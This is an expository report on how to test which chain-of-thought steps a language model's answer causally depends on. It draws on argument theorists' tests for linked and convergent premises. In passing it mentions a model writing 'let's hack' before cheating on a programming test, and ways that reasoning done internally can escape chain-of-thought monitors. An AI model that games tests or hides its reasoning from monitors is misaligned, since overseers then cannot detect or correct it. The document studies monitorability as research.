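# Testing Which Reasoning Steps a Model's Answer Depends On

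## Chains of thought and two kinds of dependence

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Given a word problem about running, a model may restate the question, multiply some numbers and check the product before answering. The result reads like a worked solution, and people use it as one. Users rely on it when they decide whether to trust an answer, and AI developers search it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Both uses assume that the answer depends on the written steps roughly as a conclusion depends on its premises. Researchers can test that assumption by changing a step and observing what happens to the answer. They usually treat each sentence as one step. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) justifies this choice on the grounds that a sentence is more coherent than a single word and less likely than a paragraph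 to combine several steps.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of them and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the end, and the longer sequence becomes the next input. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

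$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is one pass through the model plus the choice of a token, and $\oplus$ appends that token. The formula treats the user's words and the model's own words the same way. Once a model has written "that makes 9 sprints", the phrase is part of the input for every later token, whether or not it is true.

They compare the model to a person alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word between resets. This person would write intermediate results on the board, but would also do some sums in their head without writing them down, and might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. So the board carries the work forward without being a record of it. The same is true of the numbers stored by a small program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting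 problems, each from the ones before (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42). The program needs the first five to get 42, but nobody could work out the rule from them with certainty. A program that stored every number with ten added (11, 11, 12, 15, 24) would work just as well.

The whiteboard picture leaves out a way for a model to use earlier results without writing them down, which matters for the experiments. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a stack of layers, and later tokens can draw on the internal values computed at earlier positions as well as the words there. The model could recompute all of these values from the tokens, but they can carry results that no reader sees. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token, so any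 long enough series of dependent operations has to go through the text at some point. The paper describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

People first got chains of thought by using prompts such as "let's think step by step". A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write long reasoning before it answers or acts, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a highly scored final answer. When the score covers only the answer, it doesn't reward the reasoning for being a good explanation or looking respectable. Korbak and colleagues see an opportunity in this, since the reasoning may contain things that training would have removed from the answer. But the reasoning is then readable only because of the model's earlier training on human writing, and the score does nothing to keep it readable.

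### The answer as a distribution

Because a sampling procedure picks each token, the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different answer each time. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, solved on between 25% and 75% of attempts. For a problem like that it makes little sense to ask what "the" answer of the model is. The model has an answer distribution: a probability for each possible final answer, given the prompt and whatever reasoning is already in place. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines it by adding up over all the chains the model might write. In simplified notation, with $q$ for the question, $s$ for a chain and $a$ for an answer,

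$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_s P(a \mid s, q)\, P(s \mid q)$$

The factor $P(s \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes the chain $s$ when given the question $q$, and $P(a \mid s, q)$ is the probability that it then gives the answer $a$. Because the second factor also includes $q$, the answer could depend on the question directly, without depending on the chain.

The effect of a step is then a change in these probabilities. Suppose a model answers 540 on 90 of 100 runs with a certain sentence in place, and on 60 of 100 without it. The sentence has an effect of 30 percentage points even though the most common answer stays the same. An experimenter who made only one run each way would miss this effect more often than not, because both runs would give 540. Single runs can also suggest an effect where there is none, since two runs that both keep the sentence would still disagree nearly one time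 in five.

One way to handle the randomness is to turn it off, so that the model always picks the most likely token. But then a shift in probability shows up only if it changes which token ranks first, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change the rest of the text. The other way is to sample many runs. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations at each sentence and compared the distributions of answers with and without that sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is not enough to support causal claims about a reasoning model.

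Testing for dependence requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and compares the answer distributions. Observing that good reasoning goes with right answers is weak evidence of dependence, because the question influences both. A model that computes the answer immediately may well write reasoning that leads to it, and the two will then agree even if the reasoning did not affect the answer. In the notation of causal inference, $P(Y \mid do(X))$ is the probability of $Y$ after someone sets $X$, whereas $P(Y \mid X)$ is its probability among the cases where $X$ occurred without intervention.

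### Support and dependence

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) uses a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. How far does he run in a week? The answer is 540 metres.

Logical support is how far a step, if true, justifies the conclusion. Anyone who understands the sentences can judge it without access to the model. Causal dependence is how far the model's answer would change if the step changed, and measuring it requires an intervention. Suppose the model writes "3 × 3 makes 9 sprints a week". An experimenter changes the 9 to an 8, and the model still answers 540. The original step was valid and strongly supported the conclusion, but the answer did not depend on it. Now suppose the experimenter inserts "weekly distances are usually round hundreds", and the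 model answers 500. The answer depends on the inserted sentence, even though that sentence would hardly justify 500 metres if it were true.

(A false step need not be an unsupportive one. "8 sprints a week" is false, but if it were true it would justify 480 metres, and a model that goes on to 480 has reasoned correctly from a wrong premise.)

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors, from altered numbers to misleading analogies, into reasoning that had led Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, to correct answers. They cut the text after the altered step and made the model continue. Sometimes the model bypassed the error without mentioning it, sometimes it explicitly corrected it, and sometimes it followed it to a wrong answer. The model followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The two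 sets received different kinds of error, but Jia and Mu also ran a matched comparison and attributed most of the difference to task difficulty. So how heavily the same model depends on its reasoning steps can vary widely between tasks.

Readers are poor at telling the two kinds of dependence apart. In their reading test, Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence at a time from reasoning by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and recorded whether the model then wrote something different at a later position. They showed 80 people with university degrees four candidate sentences and asked which one had made the difference. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the sprint problem, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting the sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, did not change it, but deleting "Hmm,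 let me break this down step by step" did. The later sentence therefore depended on a filler phrase that gives it no support, and not on the restatement, which fully supports it. However, the deletion changed an intermediate sentence and not the answer, and both models could solve all 15 problems in the test. The filler phrase may have affected only the order of presentation.

### Through the text, around it, or both

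In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) used two interventions to test what a model's answer depends on. First, they replaced the model's written reasoning with randomised reasoning. If this lowers accuracy, the answer depends on the written reasoning. They also tried keeping the reasoning and adding a remark to the prompt in favour of a wrong answer. If accuracy falls in this case, something in the prompt affects the answer without going through the written reasoning.

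| Model and task | Accuracy with its own reasoning | With random reasoning | With a wrong suggestion in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, multiplication | 0.816 | 0.040 | 0.848 |
| GPT-4, addition | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 0.946 | 0.932 | 0.946 |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 0.996 | 0.278 | 0.978 |

When GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did multiplication, its answers depended on the written reasoning. With random reasoning it got almost nothing right, and the wrong suggestion did no harm. On addition, its answers bypassed the written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 shows both influences on addition, though the one that bypasses the reasoning amounts to less than two percentage points and counts only because it passed a significance test. On GSM8K, neither intervention changed GPT-4's results much. Fu and colleagues liken that pattern to memorising the answer. GPT-4 could equally have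 worked out the answer internally, confidently enough that a suggestion did not change it, in which case it bypassed the written reasoning on GSM8K too.

R1 first writes long exploratory thinking and then a tidier set of steps, and the table refers to the tidy steps. When Fu and colleagues randomised the thinking and left the tidy steps in place, accuracy on addition was still 0.994. The thinking can still affect the answer, because R1 normally derives the tidy steps from it. A change early in a chain can affect the answer entirely by changing later text, and an experimenter who holds the later text fixed will miss that effect.

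A model can also use both routes for different parts of one task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis. The model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then account for the patient's age within a single pass. The diagnosis fails without the text, even though the text need not mention age. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies causal mediation analysis to a similar situation, splitting the effect of a hint in the prompt into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the written reasoning.

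How much reasoning a model can do without writing it out depends on its design. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth". *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this technique lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to the report that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Two months later OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that stronger base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written text. The line between addition and multiplication in the table applies to GPT-4 and will fall elsewhere for newer models.

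### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a step as faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. An answer can depend on text that misdescribes the computation behind it. For example, a program that stores Catalan numbers with ten added to each depends on the numbers it writes, but a reader who takes them at face value will get every Catalan number wrong. A lack of dependence also doesn't prove that a text is unfaithful. If a model adds two numbers internally and then writes out the operations it performed, replacing that text with random text will not hurt the answer, even though the original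 text was accurate.

Monitorability concerns what an overseer can learn from the text. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define it as a monitor's ability to "accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", for example whether the model is about to do harm. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, so faithful reasoning in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that cannot read French. A monitor does not need to see all of the model's computation. If a model writes "let's hack" before it cheats on a programming test, that text is enough to reveal its intent. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two components, legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains what a person would need to reach the same output).

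Li and colleagues conclude that evidence for faithfulness does not by itself establish monitorability, or vice versa. Causal dependence does not establish monitorability either. In the diagnosis example, the answer depends on the text, but a monitor checking the text for the influence of age may still find no sign of it.

### More than one step

The interventions so far targeted either one step or the whole text, and the sprint problem hints at a limitation of this approach. The model could probably do without the sentence about 60 metres because the prompt contained the same figure. If the figure had appeared only in two sentences of the reasoning, deleting either one might not have changed the answer, and an experimenter who removed one sentence at a time would have concluded that neither mattered. Other steps may have little effect alone but produce the answer together.

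Argument theorists distinguish convergent premises, which each support a conclusion separately, from linked premises, which support it only together, and have devised tests to tell them apart. They drew this distinction to describe logical support. Does it also help to find the reasoning steps that a model's answer causally depends on?

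## How argument theorists test whether premises work together

### Convergent, linked and serial arguments

The terms for how premises work together come from textbooks of informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. In *Practical Logic* (1950), Monroe Beardsley used the term "convergent" and also described serial arguments, in which the conclusion drawn from one reason is itself a reason for another conclusion. Beardsley had no name for linked premises, but Stephen Thomas supplied one in a later textbook. Thomas dated the term to a 1973 edition, but Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, could not find a copy of the book from before 1977.

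Textbooks usually draw the three structures as diagrams, with an arrow for each separate line of support:

```
 Convergent        Linked          Serial

 P1      P2       P1 + P2            P1
   \    /            |               |
    v  v             v               v
     C               C               P2
                                     |
                                     v
                                     C
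```

Hitchcock illustrates linked support with the argument that there is no life on Mars because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, and it would not be if there were life there. The two premises together prove the conclusion, but neither proves it alone. The example of convergent support is an argument against capital punishment that gives several reasons, including that the death penalty violates human rights codes and that it is irreversible if the person turns out to be innocent. Someone can reject the first of these reasons and still accept the second.

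Linked and convergent arguments can share a premise. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, compare two arguments for the conclusion that a man has been swimming. The first offers two signs, his wet swimming suit and his plastered-down hair. The second says that his swimming suit is wet and that a wet swimming suit implies that one has been swimming. Most theorists call the first argument convergent and the second linked.

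The common description of linked premises as "working together" is a metaphor. Conway (1991), in *On the Distinction between Convergent and Linked Arguments*, points out that huskies can help one another pull a sled, and asks how premises, which are inert, could do so. Convergent premises also work together in a sense, since the wet suit and the plastered hair make a better case than either does alone. Theorists have therefore looked for a test, and most of the tests they propose are thought experiments in which one changes a premise and asks what happens to the support for the conclusion.

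### Walton's five tests

Douglas Walton collected five such tests in *Argument Structure* (1996). Four of them come from combining two choices. The first is whether to suppose that a premise is false or to suspend it, treating it as neither known to be true nor known to be false. The second is whether to call the argument linked only when this leaves the conclusion with no support, or also when it leaves too little support.

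A false premise can affect an argument very differently from a suspended one. In *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, Vorobej (1994) imagines an argument with 26 premises: Queen Anne is rich, Queen Beatrix is rich, and so on to Queen Zenobia, therefore all queens are rich. If Queen Beatrix is not rich, the conclusion is false even if the other 25 premises are true. If nobody knows whether she is rich, the other 25 support the conclusion almost as well as before.

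Background knowledge can have a similar effect. Stevens (2012), in *Evaluating Premise Relations*, gives the example of an argument that Jim should be punished because he used someone else's work without citing it and this violated the school's plagiarism policy. If one suspends the premise about the policy, the conclusion still has support, because people know that schools usually forbid this. If one supposes that the premise is false, Jim's case must be a legitimate exception, and the support disappears.

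To compare all the tests on one example, suppose the man with the wet suit is one of 100 guests at a campsite. The facts about the guests are as follows.

| | Guests | Of these, have been swimming |
|---|---|---|
| Wet suit, plastered hair | 20 | 18 |
| Wet suit, hair not plastered | 10 | 6 |
| Dry suit, plastered hair | 10 | 0 |
| Dry suit, hair not plastered | 60 | 0 |

With no evidence, the chance that a guest has been swimming is 24%. A wet suit raises it to 80% (24 of 30), plastered hair raises it to 60% (18 of 30), and the two together raise it to 90% (18 of 20). Let a premise count as support if it raises the chance above 24%, and let 75% be enough to accept the conclusion. The first four tests then give these results:

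| Test | Linked if, after the change, there is | Changing "his suit is wet" | Changing "his hair is plastered down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Premise false | no support | 0%: linked | 60%: convergent |
| 2. Premise false | too little support | 0%: linked | 60%: linked |
| 3. Premise suspended | no support | 60%: convergent | 80%: convergent |
| 4. Premise suspended | too little support | 60%: linked | 80%: convergent |

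So the argument is linked under the second test and convergent under the third, while the results of the first and fourth depend on which premise the analyst picks. Stevens distinguishes weak versions of the tests, in which an argument is linked if at least one premise has the effect the test looks for, from strong versions, in which every premise must have it. That removes the ambiguity, but the weak and strong versions then disagree. The fourth test's result also depends heavily on how much support counts as enough. With a threshold of 55%, each sign would be sufficient alone and the argument would be convergent, but with a threshold of 85%, neither would be and the argument would be linked.

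### More than the sum of the premises

Walton's fifth test counts an argument as linked if its premises together give the conclusion much more support than each gives separately. It sets no fixed threshold of support. Yu and Zenker show that this test treats several different proposals as one.

In Thomas's version of the test, an argument is linked if removing a premise weakens the support for the conclusion. The campsite argument counts as linked because removing a premise lowers the support from 90% to either 80% or 60%. But almost any argument with two useful premises passes this test, including the ones that theorists want to call convergent.

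In Malcolm Acock's version, the premises are linked if they give more support together than the sum of what they give individually. In the campsite example, the sum is 80 + 60 = 140%, which is more than the 90% they give together, so the argument is not linked. The result is the same if we count only the rise above 24%. However, comparing the sum with a probability is odd, because the sum can exceed 100%.

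Yanal (1991), in *Dependent and Independent Reasons*, replaces it with what he calls the ordinary sum. The first premise removes some of the uncertainty about the conclusion, and the second removes its share of what is left. If the premises separately give the conclusion probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the ordinary sum is

$$p_1 + (1 - p_1)\,p_2$$

Yanal calls premises convergent if their joint support equals the ordinary sum and linked if it exceeds that sum. In a clear case of linkage, the premises are that a woman is either in the study or in the kitchen and that she is not in the study, and the conclusion is that she is in the kitchen. Yanal supposes that the first premise alone makes the conclusion 50% likely and the second alone makes it 10% likely. The ordinary sum is 55%, but together the premises make the conclusion certain.

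In the campsite example, the ordinary sum is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, but the joint support is 90%. The argument is therefore not linked, but strictly speaking it isn't convergent either. Goddu (2003), in *Against the "Ordinary Summing" Test for Convergence*, shows that this happens with ordinary examples. Suppose the mail comes every day except Sunday, and Tom goes to work mostly on weekdays. The argument is that today is a weekday because the mail came and Tom went to work. With one plausible work schedule, the ordinary sum is 98% and the joint support is 94%. If Tom instead works every weekday, nearly every Sunday and one Saturday in a hundred, the ordinary sum is 97% and the joint support is 99.8%. Changing Tom's schedule therefore moves the same argument's joint support from below the ordinary sum to above it.

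Goddu also explains when the ordinary sum is the right figure. It gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. If Al hits a target 90% of the time, Bob hits it 80% of the time, and neither affects the other, the chance that at least one of them hits it when both shoot is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 98%. The formula works here because each shot is a possible cause of the hit. A wet suit and plastered hair are only signs of swimming, and signs don't necessarily combine this way.

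Theorists disagree about how much support two independent reasons give together. In a dispute Hitchcock describes, John Pollock holds that separate arguments justify a conclusion only as well as the strongest of them does, whereas Marcin Selinger proposes the formula $2x + 2y - 2xy - 1$ for arguments of strength $x$ and $y$. Selinger treats one half as neutral, so his formula applies the ordinary sum to how far each argument's strength exceeds one half. For the campsite argument, Pollock's rule gives 80%, Selinger's gives 84% and the ordinary sum gives 92%. The actual 90% is higher than the first two rules predict for independent reasons and lower than the third predicts. Whether two premises have a joint effect beyond their separate ones therefore depends on the rule chosen for adding the separate ones.

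Two premises can form one reason or two, but three can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one apart from the other two. Comparing the total support with an ordinary sum can't distinguish these five structures. Goddu suggests that one would also have to compare the premises pair by pair, and the number of comparisons grows quickly as premises are added.

### Vorobej's general model

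Vorobej describes all of these tests as choices within a single model. Take an argument with a set of premises $P = \{P_1, \dots, P_n\}$ and a conclusion $C$. A test needs two things:

- A function, which Vorobej calls a tinkering function, that turns $P$ into a collection $Q$ of modified premise sets.
- A relation $R$ that a modified set may bear to the conclusion, such as being irrelevant to it, or supporting it much less than the original set did.

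An argument is linked under a strong test if every set in $Q$ bears $R$ to $C$, and under a weak test if at least one set does.

The choice of function matters most. An isolation test keeps one premise at a time and discards the rest. An elimination test discards one premise at a time and keeps the rest. With three premises the modified sets are

$$Q_{\text{isolation}} = \{\{P_1\}, \{P_2\}, \{P_3\}\}$$

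$$Q_{\text{elimination}} = \{\{P_1, P_2\}, \{P_1, P_3\}, \{P_2, P_3\}\}$$

With two premises, the two functions give the same sets, so two-premise examples don't show how they differ. In the 26 queens example, one rich queen is far weaker evidence than 26, so an isolation test that requires a large loss of support classes the argument as linked. An elimination test does not, because removing one queen leaves 25. Negation tests keep one premise and suppose that all the others are false. Vorobej thinks these are too artificial, because a critic can usually show only that a premise is doubtful, not that it is false.

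Vorobej prefers elimination because a critic normally attacks one premise while the others stand. On this view a linked argument is one with a weak link: a premise whose loss would radically undermine the conclusion. To say what "radically" means, Vorobej distinguishes three types of support. Maximal support means that the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion. Intermediate support means that it gives some support but no guarantee. Null support means that it gives none. Vorobej's own test is called TRUE, for "type reduction upon elimination", and makes an argument linked if and only if

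1. it has at least two premises,
2. the premises together give the conclusion maximal or intermediate support, and
3. removing some one premise leaves a set that gives a weaker type of support.

An argument is convergent if it meets the first two conditions but not the third. If the premises give no support at all, it is neither.

The Mars argument is linked because its premises guarantee the conclusion and removing either one ends the guarantee. The campsite argument is convergent because its support stays intermediate when a premise is removed, even though it falls from 90% to 80% or 60%. Vorobej's test therefore classifies both arguments in the usual way without specifying how much support is enough.

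Vorobej's test ignores large changes in support within the intermediate type. Conway gives the example of arguing that Nadine is a platypus because she lays eggs and suckles her young. Laying eggs alone suggests a bird or a reptile, and suckling alone suggests almost any mammal, but together they leave only the platypus and the echidnas. Conway finds this argument intuitively linked. Vorobej's test classifies it as convergent, because each premise alone slightly raises the chance that Nadine is a platypus. Vorobej accepts that one could divide intermediate support into finer types, but then one must again decide how large a drop in support should count.

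The test can also classify an argument as linked when only one premise supports the conclusion. One example is the argument that a number is even because it is divisible by 4 and is somebody's favourite number. Removing the first premise destroys the support, so the test counts the argument as linked, even though the second premise contributes nothing. Vorobej recognises this and treats linkage as a property of the whole argument. It means that the argument has a weak link, but it doesn't imply that any two premises depend on each other.

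### Two kinds of convergence

Suppose instead that someone argues that a number is even because it is divisible by 4 and also divisible by 6. Each premise proves the conclusion on its own, so removing either one still leaves maximal support. There is no reduction in type, and the argument is convergent. Vorobej notes two exceptions to the rule that valid arguments are linked. One is any valid argument, like this one, whose premises divide into separate groups that each prove the conclusion. The other is any argument whose conclusion could not have been false, since removing premises cannot weaken its support.

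Vorobej doesn't see these exceptions as failures, because a critic who refutes one of two proofs has not found a weakness in the argument. But they show that "convergent" covers two different situations. The reasons against capital punishment are cumulative, so losing one weakens the case, whereas divisibility by 4 and divisibility by 6 are redundant, because either is enough alone. Some theorists reserve their equivalent of "convergent" for redundant reasons. In the school of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, each reason in "multiple argumentation" must be a conclusive defence on its own. Vorobej objects that such cases are rare in practice, and finds them in fewer than 8% of the diagrams in one textbook that uses a similar definition. Hitchcock would treat many of them as separate arguments, like the 367 proofs of the Pythagorean theorem that one website lists.

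Elimination misses redundant premises, just as deleting one sentence at a time would miss a figure that appears twice in a chain of thought, so it can't distinguish a redundant premise from an irrelevant one. Suppose an argument concludes that a number is even because it is divisible by 4, divisible by 6 and somebody's favourite. Removing any one of the three premises leaves the conclusion proved. Isolation can distinguish them, because either of the first two premises proves the conclusion alone and the third does not.

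A linked argument can also contain redundant premises. In *Walton on Argument Structure*, Goddu (2007) considers arguments of the form "P; Q; if P or Q, then R; therefore R." For example, Ann has a key, Ann knows the door code, and anyone with a key or the code can get in, so Ann can get in. The premises about the key and the code each support the conclusion only in combination with the rule about who can get in, but neither depends on the other. Removing one premise at a time identifies the rule as necessary but misses the other two premises, because either can replace the other. A single label for the whole argument therefore leaves out most of its structure.

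### Is the distinction worth drawing?

Walton and James Freeman, another theorist of argument structure, say the distinction is useful to critics who want to know how much work it will take to refute an argument. A critic has to refute only one of two linked premises, but both if they are convergent.

Goddu (2006), in *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, replies that the form of an argument does not settle this. The example is a die: it is red, it shows an odd number, so it is a cube. Goddu's version contains a slip, because all the dice that are not cubes have only even numbers, so an odd number already proves that the die is a cube. It is easy to repair. Suppose someone draws a die at random from a bag and rolls it. The bag holds ordinary red cubes, red four-sided dice with only even numbers, and blue four-sided dice with only odd numbers. Red and odd together always prove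 that the die is a cube. If 75% is enough to accept the conclusion, three different bags give:

| Red cubes | Red four-sided | Blue four-sided | Cube, given red | Cube, given odd | To defeat the argument, refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 11% | 6% | either premise |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 89% | 80% | both premises |
| 8 | 1 | 10 | 89% | 29% | "it is red" |

The argument has the same wording in every row, but what a critic must refute depends on the contents of the bag and the standard of proof. If the standard were certainty, refuting either premise would be enough in all three cases.

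I think a defender of the distinction should concede the point about form and keep the distinction.

 

Once the facts and the standard of proof are settled, each row of the table has a definite answer that a critic can use. In a 2007 paper, Goddu considers a version of Walton's theory along these lines and objects that a critic doesn't need it. The paper sets out a ten-step procedure for evaluating an argument. The critic checks whether the premises together give enough support, removes any that are false or doubtful, and checks again, without ever having to decide which premises are linked. The objection is fair if the only goal is to accept or reject a conclusion. It is weaker for someone who wants to know which premises the conclusion rests on, because the repeated checks are a way of finding out.

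Yu and Zenker object to the order of work. Theorists generally hold that one should describe the structure of an argument before judging its strength, but all five of Walton's tests require a judgement of strength first. Vorobej had already answered a similar complaint. Evaluation has many stages, and a rough judgement early on can guide the later ones, for example by sending a critic straight to a weak link. (Whether the complaint applies at all to effects that an experimenter measures in a model is a separate question.)

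Their problem of implicit premises is harder to dismiss. Both arguments about the swimmer include the premise that his suit is wet. If the argument from two signs is convergent because each sign is sufficient, then the wet suit is sufficient alone, which contradicts calling the other argument linked because neither of its premises is sufficient. Analysts could resolve the contradiction by adding an unstated premise to the argument from two signs, that a wet suit implies swimming. But then they could add it to the other argument too, where it would make the stated rule superfluous and the premises would no longer be linked.

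This contradiction depends on a fixed threshold for sufficiency. Vorobej's test compares each reduced set of premises with the full set from the same argument, so the wet suit can consistently give intermediate support in both arguments. Adding the rule guarantees the conclusion, while adding plastered hair does not. Any removal test still requires a decision about background knowledge, because if everyone already knows the rule, deleting the sentence that states it removes no information.

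Freeman (2024), in *Reply to Yu and Zenker*, instead defends a definition based on relevance. Suppose Martina scored in the 98th percentile on a test, and anyone who did so will get a scholarship. These premises are linked because one has to take them together to see why they are a reason to expect that she will get a scholarship. If the second premise is instead that Martina is a gifted soccer player, each premise is a reason by itself. But both arguments again include the same premise, her test score, which seems no less relevant in the first than in the second. Yu and Zenker had made the same objection to Freeman's earlier work.

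Hitchcock rejects removal tests altogether and calls support convergent if the premises divide into groups that are each independently relevant to the conclusion, and linked if they do not. This definition implies nothing about what happens when a premise is removed. Hitchcock adds to the Mars argument the false premise that Mars is an asteroid. The support is still linked, but removing that premise does not weaken the argument. This is a counterexample to any test that requires every premise to matter, but not to Vorobej's, which requires only one to matter. Hitchcock also warns that doubting a premise can weaken an argument more than leaving the premise out. An argument that doctors should not deceive patients may look moderately good without its general moral principle, but weak if the principle is included and looks questionable.

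Hitchcock still finds the distinction useful. A critic who treats reasons as convergent knows to check separately whether each one is relevant, as people do when they list the pros and cons of a decision. But there may be no fact of the matter about which structure some arguments have.

Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, proposes a way to identify an argument's structure without judging its strength. An argument scheme is a common pattern of reasoning, such as arguing from a sign or from expert opinion. An argument is linked if it can contain only one instance of a scheme, and convergent if it can contain several, of the same scheme or different ones. The wet suit and the plastered hair are two signs, so that argument is convergent. The wet suit and the rule about wet suits form one argument from a sign, so that argument is linked. The method also works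 when an argument has extra premises. "Buffett is an expert in investing, and says that Coca-Cola is worth investing in" is still one appeal to expert opinion even if someone splits it into four sentences.

Yu's method works whether the premises are true or false, and it avoids the contradiction about the wet suit. It requires analysts to agree on how many instances of a scheme an argument contains, so Yu relies on an existing catalogue of 65 types of scheme. More seriously, counting schemes doesn't measure how much any premise matters. Nadine's eggs and Nadine's milk are two signs that she is a platypus, so the argument is convergent, no matter how much stronger the signs are together. Divisibility by 4 and divisibility by 6 are also convergent, although either alone would be enough to establish the conclusion.

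## Turning premise tests into experiments on a chain of thought

To decide whether two premises are linked, an argument theorist imagines removing one and judges how much support remains for the conclusion. An experimenter can adapt this test to a language model by deleting a sentence from its chain of thought, asking for the answer again and counting how often it changes. The adaptation is this report's own, since the theorists were writing about arguments between people.

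### A measure to replace support

The experiments need something measurable in place of degrees of support. Suppose a model wrote a chain of steps and then gave the answer $a$ to the question $q$. For any set $S$ of those steps, let $v(S)$ be the probability that the model gives the same answer when it sees only the question and the steps in $S$, in their original order, and has to answer at once:

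$$v(S) = P(a \mid q, S)$$

The experimenter chooses $S$, so $v(S)$ is a probability under intervention. It is $v(\text{all})$ when the whole chain is in place and $v(\text{none})$ when only the question is. The answer $a$ need not be correct, because a wrong answer can also depend on its steps.

| Test on premises | Experiment on steps | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one premise, keep the rest (elimination) | Delete one step | $v(\text{all})$ with $v(\text{all but that step})$ |
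| Suppose that one premise is false | Corrupt one step | $v(\text{all})$ with the result for the altered chain |
| Keep one premise, discard the rest (isolation) | Present one step alone | $v(\text{that step})$ with $v(\text{none})$ |
| Keep one premise, suppose that the rest are false (negation) | Corrupt every step but one | $v(\text{all})$ with the result for the altered chain |
| Judge how much support a set of premises gives | Keep only those steps and sample many answers | $v(S)$ with $v(\text{none})$ |

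*ICE* (2026), a method for evaluating explanations of model behaviour, includes preliminary versions of two of these operations. "Step-delete" removes a step, joins the remaining steps and has the model answer again, while "step-retain" shows the model only some of the steps.

Corruption does not fit into $v(S)$, because an altered step is a new piece of text. Vorobej similarly argues that isolation and elimination only block a claim from consideration, whereas negation asserts something else. If an experimenter changes "9 sprints" to "8 sprints", the chain loses a reason for 540 metres and gains a reason for 480. A model that switches to 480 has used the altered sentence, but it might still have answered 540 if the experimenter had deleted the original sentence instead. So corruption can show that a model uses a step without showing that it needs the step.

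### Four structures with two steps

Suppose someone asks a model how many seats a theatre has, and it writes two steps and answers 540. The steps could be related in several ways:

- They are linked if one gives the number of rows and the other gives the number of seats in each row.
- They are redundant if each reports the total from a different guidebook.
- They are cumulative if they are two hesitant recollections of the total, each of which makes the answer more likely.
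- They are inert if the model would have answered 540 anyway.

Here are invented figures for each case:

| Structure | $v(\text{none})$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(\text{both})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Redundant | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cumulative | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Inert | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The effect of deleting step 1 is $v(\text{both}) - v(2)$, and the effect of step 1 alone is $v(1) - v(\text{none})$. The interaction is the joint effect of the two steps minus the sum of their separate effects, which simplifies to

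$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\text{none})$$

It also equals the effect of deleting either step minus the effect of that step alone. The figures above give:

| Structure | Deleting 1 | Deleting 2 | 1 alone | 2 alone | Deleting both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Redundant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.75 |
| Cumulative | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0 |
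| Inert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

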